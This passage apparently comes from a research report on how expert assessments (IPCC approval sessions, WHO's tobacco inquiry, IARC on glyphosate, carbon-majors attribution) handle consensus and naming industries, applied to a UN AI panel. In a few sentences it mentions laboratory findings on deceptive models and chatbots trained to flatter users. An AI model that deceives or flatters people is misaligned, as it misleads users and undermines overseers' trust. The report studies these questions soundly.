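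Political attacks cannot be the only cause of this caution, though. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular, and no industry was pressing them to resist it.

The IPCC has also erred toward overstatement. Its first assessment, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Its 2007 statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of ten specialists with widely differing views. The IPCC also predicted in its 2007 assessment that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. This prediction, discussed in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, was badly wrong, and reviewers did not catch it.

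The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. IPCC scientists have underestimated some important changes more often than they have overestimated them, but the cases are few, and most of the comparisons include sea level. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that two of the main comparisons use much of the same data. They also accept that models may lag behind reality for purely physical reasons, when a system starts changing faster than before. Oppenheimer worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

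The pattern also does not show that consensus is the cause. Establishing that would require comparing panel members' private forecasts with the published one. Shanklin's remark and the higher sea-level estimates that followed the 2007 report suggest that consensus is responsible, and the researchers suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups, but they leave the question to further research.

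### The Berlin session of 2014

Government delegates have a different motive, since many of them also negotiate climate treaties. In April 2014, delegations from about 195 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The draft contained figures that sorted countries into four groups by income. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, almost everyone had something to dislike in them. Rich countries have contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution and do not like the implication that they must do more. Emerging economies account for most of the recent growth in emissions, which could weaken their position in later negotiations.

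The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, cites people close to the talks who said that Saudi Arabia objected to the income groups and that several other countries supported it. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) counted three figures and ten panels showing emissions by region or income group that were cut from the final summary. The figures remained in the longer report.

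The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who shared responsibility for drafting it, described what happened in a letter to the session's three co-chairs, which he published two weeks after the session as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Delegates reached the section at about ten on a Friday night and would not discuss it in the full meeting. The co-chairs gave a smaller group two hours to find acceptable wording. To get every government's consent, the group removed whatever made any of them uncomfortable, which was almost 75% of the text. Mach and colleagues, who start from an earlier draft, put the cut at 66%, from 677 words to 233.

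Stavins thought the delegates had an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", because the IPCC had asked treaty negotiators to approve a critical assessment of their own treaties. He did not accuse any particular country of bad faith. He stressed that the chapters themselves remained intact and urged the IPCC to direct readers to them.

In their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the co-chairs acknowledged that the deletions were made because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings, but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text. This is a weak defence, since Stavins later explained in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website that he had given in because a refusal "would have brought down the house of cards".

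Others who wrote the same assessment argued about the session in the journal *Science*. David Victor, an American political scientist, blamed the institution itself. He told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and recommended that the public look to national assessments for those. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that governments feel some ownership of a summary they have approved, which distinguishes it from many technical reports, and that shielding the scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy. They proposed that scientists and governments talk more, and earlier.

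Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, thought both sides had missed the real difficulty. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he identified it as "the entanglement of facts and values". The choice of country groups illustrates his point. A chart of emissions since 1850 makes Europe and the United States look most responsible, while a chart of growth since 2000 draws attention to China, and both can be accurate. A government that objects to one chart may have a fair complaint about the choice, but printing both in the summary could have resolved it. Leaving both out gave readers less information.

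### Ordinary approval sessions

The Berlin session was unusually tense, and governments rarely cut so much. Mach and colleagues compared drafts of eight IPCC summaries with the published versions and found that all eight had grown, by 17% to 53%. They also classified all 886 revisions to one of them, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, by purpose. Scientists made 598 of these before the session, after reading governments' written comments, mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 were made during the session and more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples, and balance or emphasis.

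Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote that summary, so he was partly judging his own work. The word counts are also a poor guide to whether findings became weaker, because adding "in some regions, depending on local conditions" makes a sentence longer but less definite. Field said that some statements came out "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements", although he considered the result fully consistent with the science. He was less positive about the process in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) than in his study, saying that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, while governments have a "one-way valve" and can only take them out.

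Governments do approve some politically awkward findings. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's reports, the scientists had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared their text with it in mind. The carbon budget text was among the last parts of the summary to be approved, and the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. The carbon budget is an alarming figure, but it covers the whole world and does not divide responsibility among countries, unlike figures that delegates deleted in Berlin.

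Governments can also try to change a text long before the final session. In October 2021 the BBC reported on leaked comments about drafts of the sixth assessment. Saudi Arabia wanted to remove phrases about the need for urgent action, and Australia asked the authors to delete a reference to fossil fuel lobbyists' influence on climate policy. The authors were free to refuse these requests, and the BBC found that most comments were constructive.

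To find out how often authors agree, Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied all 4,954 official comments on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, a separate set from the leaked comments. They found that authors incorporated 31% of the comments and that 8% led to deletions.

Crippa and Bayer treat the high acceptance rate as a sign of substantial political influence, but accepted comments also include good corrections. For example, one American commenter asked why solar panels and wind turbines with the same capacity produced different amounts of electricity. The explanation added in response improved the summary.

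Their finding about nationality is more worrying. Authors were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to accept a government's comment when about a third of the academics responsible for the passage worked in that country than when none did. The pattern was weaker for deletions, and did not clearly appear among authors who worked outside universities and research institutes, some of them for ministries. Crippa and Bayer therefore suspect career incentives, such as appointments and research funding, and doubt that governments put direct pressure on authors. However, authors showed no preference for their own government in a survey experiment that randomly assigned nationalities to invented comments. Only 167 authors took part, and Crippa and Bayer estimate that the experiment needed about 400.

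Recent disputes concern what the IPCC's next reports will cover. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*, some delegations pushed to weaken or remove accepted scientific terms from the outlines of the seventh assessment. The outline on physical science largely kept its core concepts, and the outlines on impacts and emission cuts were the ones mainly weakened. In late 2025, after two years of argument, governments still had not agreed on a timetable for the reports, according to the group's *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*.

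### Bold claims about machines, caution about people

Because the UN Panel has no approval session, governments have less power to weaken its findings. They also lack the sense of ownership that Dubash and his co-authors value, so they have less reason to defend the findings.

Agreement among the members could still have weakened the Preliminary Report, but they do not seem to have avoided alarming material. They included both the laboratory findings on deceptive models and the disputed warning about loss of control. A group that always chose the least alarming wording would have softened or omitted both passages.

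This counts against a general bias towards caution but does not rule one out. The members may privately expect worse than they wrote, as Ressa implied when she called the report the floor of their concern. Climate researchers could check old projections against measured sea levels, but nobody has a similar record for AI yet.

Perhaps the caution applies to claims about actors. The Panel wrote boldly about what models do, but when it described a particular injury, it was reticent about who was responsible. Governments similarly accepted a carbon budget for the world but not a chart of emissions by income group. The cause would have to be different, because the delegates in Berlin were protecting their countries' negotiating positions, while the Panel's members have promised to take no instructions.

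Some members' employers have a stake in the matter. Suppose that the four members with main jobs at large American technology firms each had a 50% chance of accepting a sentence about developers, and the other 36 each had a 98% chance. Nothing suggests that the four objected to anything, but in this example the sentence would pass about 3% of the time if every member had to agree, and about 91% of the time if it needed 36 of the 40 votes. A few reluctant members could therefore seldom block a sentence unless the required majority was very high or their colleagues gave way to avoid a quarrel.

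Differences in evidence explain part of the pattern, since the claims about deceptive models come from published experiments and the account of the boy's death comes from his mother's testimony. These differences do not explain why the coding assistants are unnamed.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted the IPCC to produce more short reports on particular dangers, written by small groups or even by competing teams. The Panel could try this with its thematic briefs. If two teams wrote separately about chatbots and children, readers would see where experts differ before anyone edited out the disagreements. However, as Oweke notes, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

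The members could also test whether they are cautious about naming actors. Before discussing a draft, each member would privately rate pairs of sentences based on the same evidence, such as "chatbots trained on users' approval flatter people more" and "developers who train chatbots on users' approval make them flatter people more". They would rate the pairs again after the discussion. If the sentences that name the actor scored lower from the start, the caution would be the members' own. If they scored lower only afterwards, the discussion would be the more likely cause.

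## What happened when scientific assessments named an industry

Members of the UN Panel would have good reason to avoid saying who is responsible for harms if other assessors had lost influence by doing so. Few international bodies have tried to assign responsibility. In 2000, WHO published a report accusing tobacco companies, and in 2024 it published another on four industries. Between those reports, its cancer agency assessed whether a widely used weedkiller could cause cancer. The IPCC attributes global warming to human activity, and researchers outside it have since divided the responsibility among companies. Experiments have also tested how people react when scientists take sides or disagree in public.

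### The WHO inquiry into tobacco companies

In October 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of WHO, asked four outside experts whether tobacco companies had tried to undermine its work against smoking. Thomas Zeltner, director of the Swiss public health office, led the group, which included a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. American lawsuits had forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. The experts and eight researchers searched them for six months, found more than 700 relevant documents, and published the results in WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

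The assessments named companies and described what each had done. In November 1988, Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan to counter 26 threats to the industry. WHO's tobacco programme was at the top of the list. A company paper from the following January proposed to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" WHO's initiatives. Other documents described a growers' association that served as a front for lobbying in developing countries, and payments to WHO's consultants. The companies also spent millions of dollars trying to stop or influence a study of passive smoking and lung cancer.

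The experts were careful about whom they accused, using "tobacco companies" only to mean two or more of the eight companies and industry bodies whose files they had. They warned that most of the files came from before 1995 and concerned the United States. British American Tobacco, which ran one of the archives, took about 11 weeks to supply copies and withheld two documents.

Their verdict was bolder. They wrote that it was "reasonable to believe" the companies' conduct had caused significant harm, though nobody might ever know how many deaths it caused, and that the conduct "must be condemned". The documents prove the conduct, but the harm is an inference and the condemnation is a moral judgement. The experts also made 58 recommendations, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), and wanted WHO to help countries find out whether they could claim compensation. The UN Panel could do none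 of this under its mandate, even though WHO printed a disclaimer much like the Panel's, stating that the text gave the experts' views and not WHO policy.

Philip Morris admitted that the Boca Raton meeting had taken place but denied that its purpose was to undermine WHO, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*. A spokeswoman for one tobacco company told CBS News that she did not understand what the report was meant to achieve, and that her company wanted to end years of argument with regulators. The memos were in public archives, so the companies could hardly deny that they existed, though they could argue about their meaning.

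### From the inquiry to a treaty

Governments took up the accusation quickly. In 2001 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, passed a resolution that cited the inquiry and stated that the industry had spent years deliberately undermining efforts by governments and WHO to combat smoking. Two years later the Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC). Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Fooks (2017) calls it the first provision of its kind in an international treaty.

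In 2008, governments agreed on the WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, preferably in public, and to refuse partnerships with them. They begin by quoting the Assembly's resolution, so the connection between the experts' finding and the rule is documented.

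The inquiry deserves only part of the credit. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri argue in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) that Article 5.3 grew out of research on company documents that first appeared in 1995, and they date the start of treaty negotiations to 1996. They consider the article an essential foundation for later progress against smoking. Gilmore has spent much of her career studying the industry's conduct, so she knows the record well but is not a neutral judge of the remedy.

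The article has also worked less well than its wording suggests. Governments must obey it but are only "encouraged" to follow the guidelines. Hawkins and Holden (2018), in *European Union implementation of Article 5.3*, report that earlier studies found governments applying it piecemeal. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?* compares six European countries and finds that where the industry dominated policy, governments tended to read the article mainly as a duty to be transparent. Gilmore and her co-authors add that tobacco companies now often work through front groups and approach ministries other than health, where officials know little about the treaty.

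### Four industries and 2.7 million deaths

WHO's European office, which covers 53 countries including Russia and those of Central Asia, went further in June 2024. Its director, Hans Kluge, said that four industries (tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels) "kill at least 7,000 people in our region every day", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. News reports put the yearly total at 2.7 million, about a quarter of all deaths in the region.

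The figures come from *Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (2024), by Jappe Eckhardt and dozens of other writers.

| Cause | Deaths in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1,151,575 |
| Fossil fuels, through air pollution | 578,908 |
| Alcohol | 426,857 |
| Food (salt, processed meat, sugary drinks and trans fats) | 391,139 |
| Risks at work | 174,732 |
| Total | 2,723,211 |

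The total includes deaths from workplace risks, such as exposure to carcinogens, in any industry. Without those deaths, the four products account for about 2.55 million deaths a year, or just under 7,000 a day. Kluge's figure was therefore roughly right, but the newspapers blamed the four industries for about 175,000 too many deaths.

The estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease, a research project based at the University of Washington. For each product, researchers combine the share of people exposed to it with the extra risk they run. If 30% of adults smoke and smokers are 15 times as likely as others to die of lung cancer, the share of lung cancer deaths due to smoking is 0.3 × 14 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 14), or about 81%.

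This calculation attributes deaths to smoking. It contains no information about advertising or lobbying, so it can't show how many people would have lived if the companies had behaved better. Eckhardt and his co-authors present separate evidence on conduct in 35 case studies, including some about British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and McDonald's. Few people would object to attributing deaths from cigarettes to the tobacco industry. Attributing deaths from salt, the largest item under food, to the food industry is harder to defend because the estimate includes salt that people add at home.

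Adding the rows together may also count some deaths twice, since a man who smoked and drank heavily may appear under both tobacco and alcohol. But the total could still be too low, because WHO's own estimate of alcohol deaths in the region is more than twice the one in the table.

Industry groups objected, according to The Irish Times' *Tobacco, alcohol, processed foods and fossil fuels kill 2.7m a year* (2024). FoodDrinkEurope, which represents food companies, called the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels "irresponsible and outrageously misleading" and pointed out that there is no agreed definition of ultra-processed food. The definition problem is a fair criticism of Kluge's statement but not of the estimate, which researchers based on salt, processed meat, sugary drinks and trans fats. The spirits industry criticized the method in general terms. Tobacco Europe, which represents the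 three largest manufacturers, spoke of its investment in less harmful products.

Governments had reviewed the text and helped pay for it, but they did not stop any of this, and Belgium's deputy prime minister spoke at the launch. A UN agency can therefore name industries, and even companies, with governments involved, although reviewing a text does not give a government the power to block it. The writers also left out the fossil fuel industry's conduct, citing a lack of time and resources.

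The report had little visible effect on the next global agreement on these diseases. The May 2025 first draft of the agreement, a UN declaration, would have committed countries to raising taxes on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks. By August negotiators had removed sugary drinks and asked countries only to "consider" the other taxes, according to The Examination's *Draft UN declaration rolls back proposed restrictions on sugary drinks, tobacco* (2025). Health groups blamed pressure from the industries but gave the news site no evidence. The final draft listed air pollution as a main cause of disease without mentioning fossil fuels, according to Fletcher's *UN Declaration on Noncommunicable Diseases Fails to Win Approval* (2025).

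Researchers quoted in the University of Bath's *Down but not out* (2025) objected that the negotiators' phrase "the private sector" was too vague, since it covers a maker of essential medicines, a bicycle repair shop and a tobacco company alike. Critics make a similar complaint about the UN Panel. The United States rejected even this cautious text in September. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in December, according to the UN Task Force's *Fourth High-level Meeting on NCDs*.

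### Glyphosate

In March 2015, 17 experts met in Lyon at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO agency whose passive-smoking study the tobacco companies had tried to influence. They classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They judged the evidence to be limited in humans and sufficient in laboratory animals. They did not accuse any company.

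A month before the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in March 2015, Monsanto staff wrote a plan that included a step to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. Lawyers later obtained the plan in court. After the classification, the company called the finding junk science and demanded a retraction. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the science committee in the US House of Representatives, raised the possibility of cutting IARC's American funding, and his committee held a hearing on the agency in 2018.

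Respected regulators also agreed with Monsanto that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The European Food Safety Authority reached that conclusion in November 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later reached a similar view. Part of the disagreement with IARC came from different methods. IARC experts assess whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators mostly assess how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Regulators also considered unpublished company studies, which IARC's rules exclude.

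Those rules also kept out some independent evidence. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chairman of the IARC group had known of unpublished results from a large American study, which found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer of most concern. The results published later that year covered more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides for a living. A statistician who had advised the IARC group later worked for law firms suing Monsanto, which gave IARC's critics another argument.

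The European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate for five years in 2017. In 2023 its member governments did not reach the required majority for or against another renewal, so the European Commission extended the approval by ten years. The classification had more effect in American courts, where people with cancer cited it against Monsanto. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought the company, agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting that Roundup causes cancer.

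Leaving out the company's name therefore gave IARC little protection, because it was widely known who made Roundup. If the UN Panel reported that a particular kind of chatbot harms teenagers, and one company made most of those chatbots, the Panel could face the same reaction and would be drawn into lawsuits even if it had not named the company. However, IARC still classifies substances and has not withdrawn the finding.

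### Dividing global warming among companies

The IPCC wrote in 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called that influence "unequivocal". The term "human influence" covers both oil companies and rice farmers. Someone outside the IPCC published the first full account of the oil companies' share 19 years after the 1995 statement.

In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), Richard Heede, an independent researcher in the United States, traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers, including Chevron, ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco. He collected production figures for coal, oil, gas and cement, many from companies' own reports, and calculated how much greenhouse gas each product released. Burning a barrel of oil, for example,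 releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Heede could say how much each producer had contributed to emissions, but not what damage those emissions had done. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated that damage. They ran a climate model with all historical emissions, then again without those of one company, and took the difference as the company's effect on global temperature. From this they estimated how much hotter the company's emissions had made the hottest days in each region, and how much that heat had reduced economic growth. They put the losses linked to Chevron between 1991 and 2020 at $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

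Yann Quilcaille and colleagues used a similar comparison in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025). They studied 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and found that the emissions of 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century. Even one of the smaller producers had emitted enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the earlier climate.

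Both studies assign all the carbon dioxide from a fuel to the company that sold it. An accountant could instead assign it to the driver who burned the fuel, or split it between the two. No physical measurement can determine which rule is right, but anyone who knows which one the researchers used can check their arithmetic.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, used Heede's accounts in a lawsuit against the German energy company RWE. He sued in 2015 because a melting glacier threatened his home, and asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, the company's share of emissions in those accounts. A German court dismissed his claim in 2025 because the risk to his house was too small, but held that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such damage. Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that make fossil fuel producers pay towards the costs of climate change, and the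 US Justice Department sued both states in 2025.

The climate case is the best evidence for letting others name the companies responsible. The IPCC established the cause of climate change, and outsiders used its science to work out which companies had contributed. The IPCC also kept governments involved, though some of them own companies on Heede's list. The disadvantage is the long wait, which would be worse for AI because a company might replace a product several times before anyone assessed it.

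### Comparable data on AI

Each attribution depended on a particular kind of data, and AI researchers have some kinds but not others.

| Case | Named | Data that made it possible | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO inquiry, 2000 | Particular companies | Internal documents released through lawsuits | A few documents and company reports; no comparable archive |
| WHO Europe, 2024 | Four industries, with some companies in case studies | Surveys of use, and decades of studies of risk | Figures on use, mostly from companies; few long studies of risk |
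| Glyphosate, 2015 | A substance | Studies of people and animals exposed to the same chemical | Studies of particular models, which companies soon change |
| Carbon majors, 2014 and 2025 | Particular companies | Production figures, and a gas that has the same effect whoever emits it | Data centres' emissions; no common unit for most other harms |

The tobacco archive exists largely because the state of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies and settled in 1998 on terms that kept their documents public. Researchers still use them: *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a study of how tobacco companies tried to influence the FCTC, reviewed more than 4,500. By contrast, Megan Garcia's settlement with Character.AI was confidential. If the eight states suing OpenAI settle, they could ask for its safety documents to be made public, which might help a future panel more than a fine would.

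An estimate like WHO Europe's would require knowing how many people use chatbots in a risky way and how much such use raises the risk of illness. OpenAI's figures on users in crisis come close to the first number, but nobody knows the second. To measure it, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users for years. The chatbots would change during that time, unlike glyphosate, which has been the same molecule since farmers began spraying it in the 1970s. OpenAI changed how GPT-4o behaved with a single update.

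Climate scientists have another advantage. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Chevron warms the planet exactly as much as a tonne from Gazprom, so researchers can divide the damage among companies by counting tonnes. But a thousand conversations with one chatbot may do far more harm than a thousand with another, so dividing AI's harms by market share would attribute as much harm to a careful company as to a careless one with the same number of users. The exception is the pollution from generating electricity for data centres, which researchers could divide among companies much as Heede did.

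AI researchers can run experiments that the others could not. They can randomly assign adults to different versions of a chatbot for a few weeks and compare the results, whereas nobody could ethically assign teenagers to smoke for ten years. The UN Panel's figures on persuasion come from this kind of experiment. Even without any company's internal records, such studies could support a finding about developers who choose a harmful design, but the studies are too short to detect most illnesses.

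### Scientists who take sides

The historical cases show how companies and governments reacted to assessments, but not whether the public trusted the assessments less. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher, Teresa Myers and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on scientists who advocate. The researchers showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding or its dangers, while others called for action or a particular policy.

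Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, so readers seem to have reacted to the policy rather than to advocacy itself.

The experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. With about 205 people per post, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A loss of 0.1 standard deviations would probably have gone unnoticed, yet it could matter to a panel that reports every year.

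Floyd Zhang found a much larger effect when an institution took sides. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), he told some of 4,260 Americans that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, while others read about an unrelated subject. The endorsement sharply reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and somewhat reduced their trust in scientists in general. When Zhang offered them articles on vaccines, they were more than a third less likely to ask for *Nature*'s. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement did little to change opinions of the candidates.

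Newer work suggests that the penalty depends on how partisan a scientist appears. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed about 3,700 Americans fictional academics whose political posts differed. Participants found neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly an academic expressed a left-wing or right-wing view, the less participants trusted them. Trust fell most among participants with opposing political views.

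Naming a chatbot company as the cause of a harm falls somewhere between reporting a danger and endorsing a candidate. Few people in Kenya or Brazil feel as strongly about OpenAI as Trump supporters felt about Biden. But if a panel accused an American company and left out a Chinese one, or the reverse, readers might think it was taking sides between the countries, which would make Zhang's result more relevant.

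All three experiments used Americans, whose politics are unusually divided. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, surveyed 71,922 people. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about half of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. People who say this in a survey may still object when a scientist criticises a company they like, so the survey does not replace an experiment.

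### Telling the public about agreement and dissent

Defenders of consensus might expect people to believe a finding more readily when told that scientists agree on it. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis.

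The first message corrected people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, so about 68% of its readers gave a higher estimate than the average person who had not seen it. It raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the question, so about 52% to 54% of its readers expressed stronger belief than the average person who had not seen it. It did not directly increase support for public action, and adding the word "crisis" made no further difference. Both messages worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement, including those who distrusted climate scientists.

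Telling people about a scientific consensus therefore convinces them that scientists agree, but changes their other opinions much less. Most people had probably heard about climate change before they saw such a message, while fewer have a settled view on whether chatbots cause depression. A message that forty experts agree on the chatbot question could therefore have more effect. It could also have less, because forty people are easier to dismiss than 97% of a profession.

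Dissent may have a stronger effect than agreement. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen varied Americans' beliefs about how many scientists were sceptical about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority noticeably reduced support for acting on the problem. This is a reason not to publish every disagreement on the UN Panel, though the researchers measured support for a policy rather than trust in the scientists.

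Printing the size of each side may not be enough to prevent this. Derek Koehler, in *Can journalistic false balance distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), gave people a count of how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had seen the same counts. A minority statement in the Panel's report could have the same effect if it had as much space as the majority's reply.

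Uncertainty about a number seems to do less damage than disagreement among scientists. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. In a 2020 review of such experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among scientists tended to have worse effects than a margin of error.

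The Panel could therefore publish ranges with little downside, and use minority statements only where a range cannot express the dispute. None of these experiments measured what happens when people discover that a panel hid a disagreement. That comparison matters most to Tucker and her colleagues, who want the Panel to publish its disputes, and to anyone who worries about the press coverage if it does.

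### Whether naming a company costs a panel trust

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to an expert panel that blames a company for a harm. Experiments have tested a scientist who recommended policies (Kotcher), *Nature*'s endorsement of a politician, and messages describing agreement among scientists (Većkalov). Fausey and Boroditsky's study of the restaurant fire comes closer in one respect, because it varied whether a sentence named the person responsible. But it measured how much people blamed her, not whether they trusted the author.

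Researchers could fill the gap with an experiment that presents one invented finding in four versions. The first would attribute teenagers' depression to chatbots, the second to developers who trained chatbots to keep users talking, the third to the industry and the fourth to Company X. All participants would read that the same forty experts had agreed on the finding. They would then say how much they trusted the panel, whether they thought it favoured a country, and which remedy they would support. The researchers could make Company X American for some participants and Chinese for others, and run the study in both countries.

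Detecting a loss of trust of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per version, or some 6,300 in each country, and more if the Company X version were split by nationality. A study of that size is affordable. If trust fell only in the version naming Company X, the members could write about developers with less worry. If it already fell in the version mentioning developers, they would have to weigh that loss against the risk of pointing governments to the wrong remedy.

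A public survey would still not show how governments react, which is the co-chairs' main concern. Officials are harder to recruit than the public, and their private answers may differ from what their governments instruct them to say in Geneva. Even with 700 officials, 175 for each of four versions, researchers could detect only a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.
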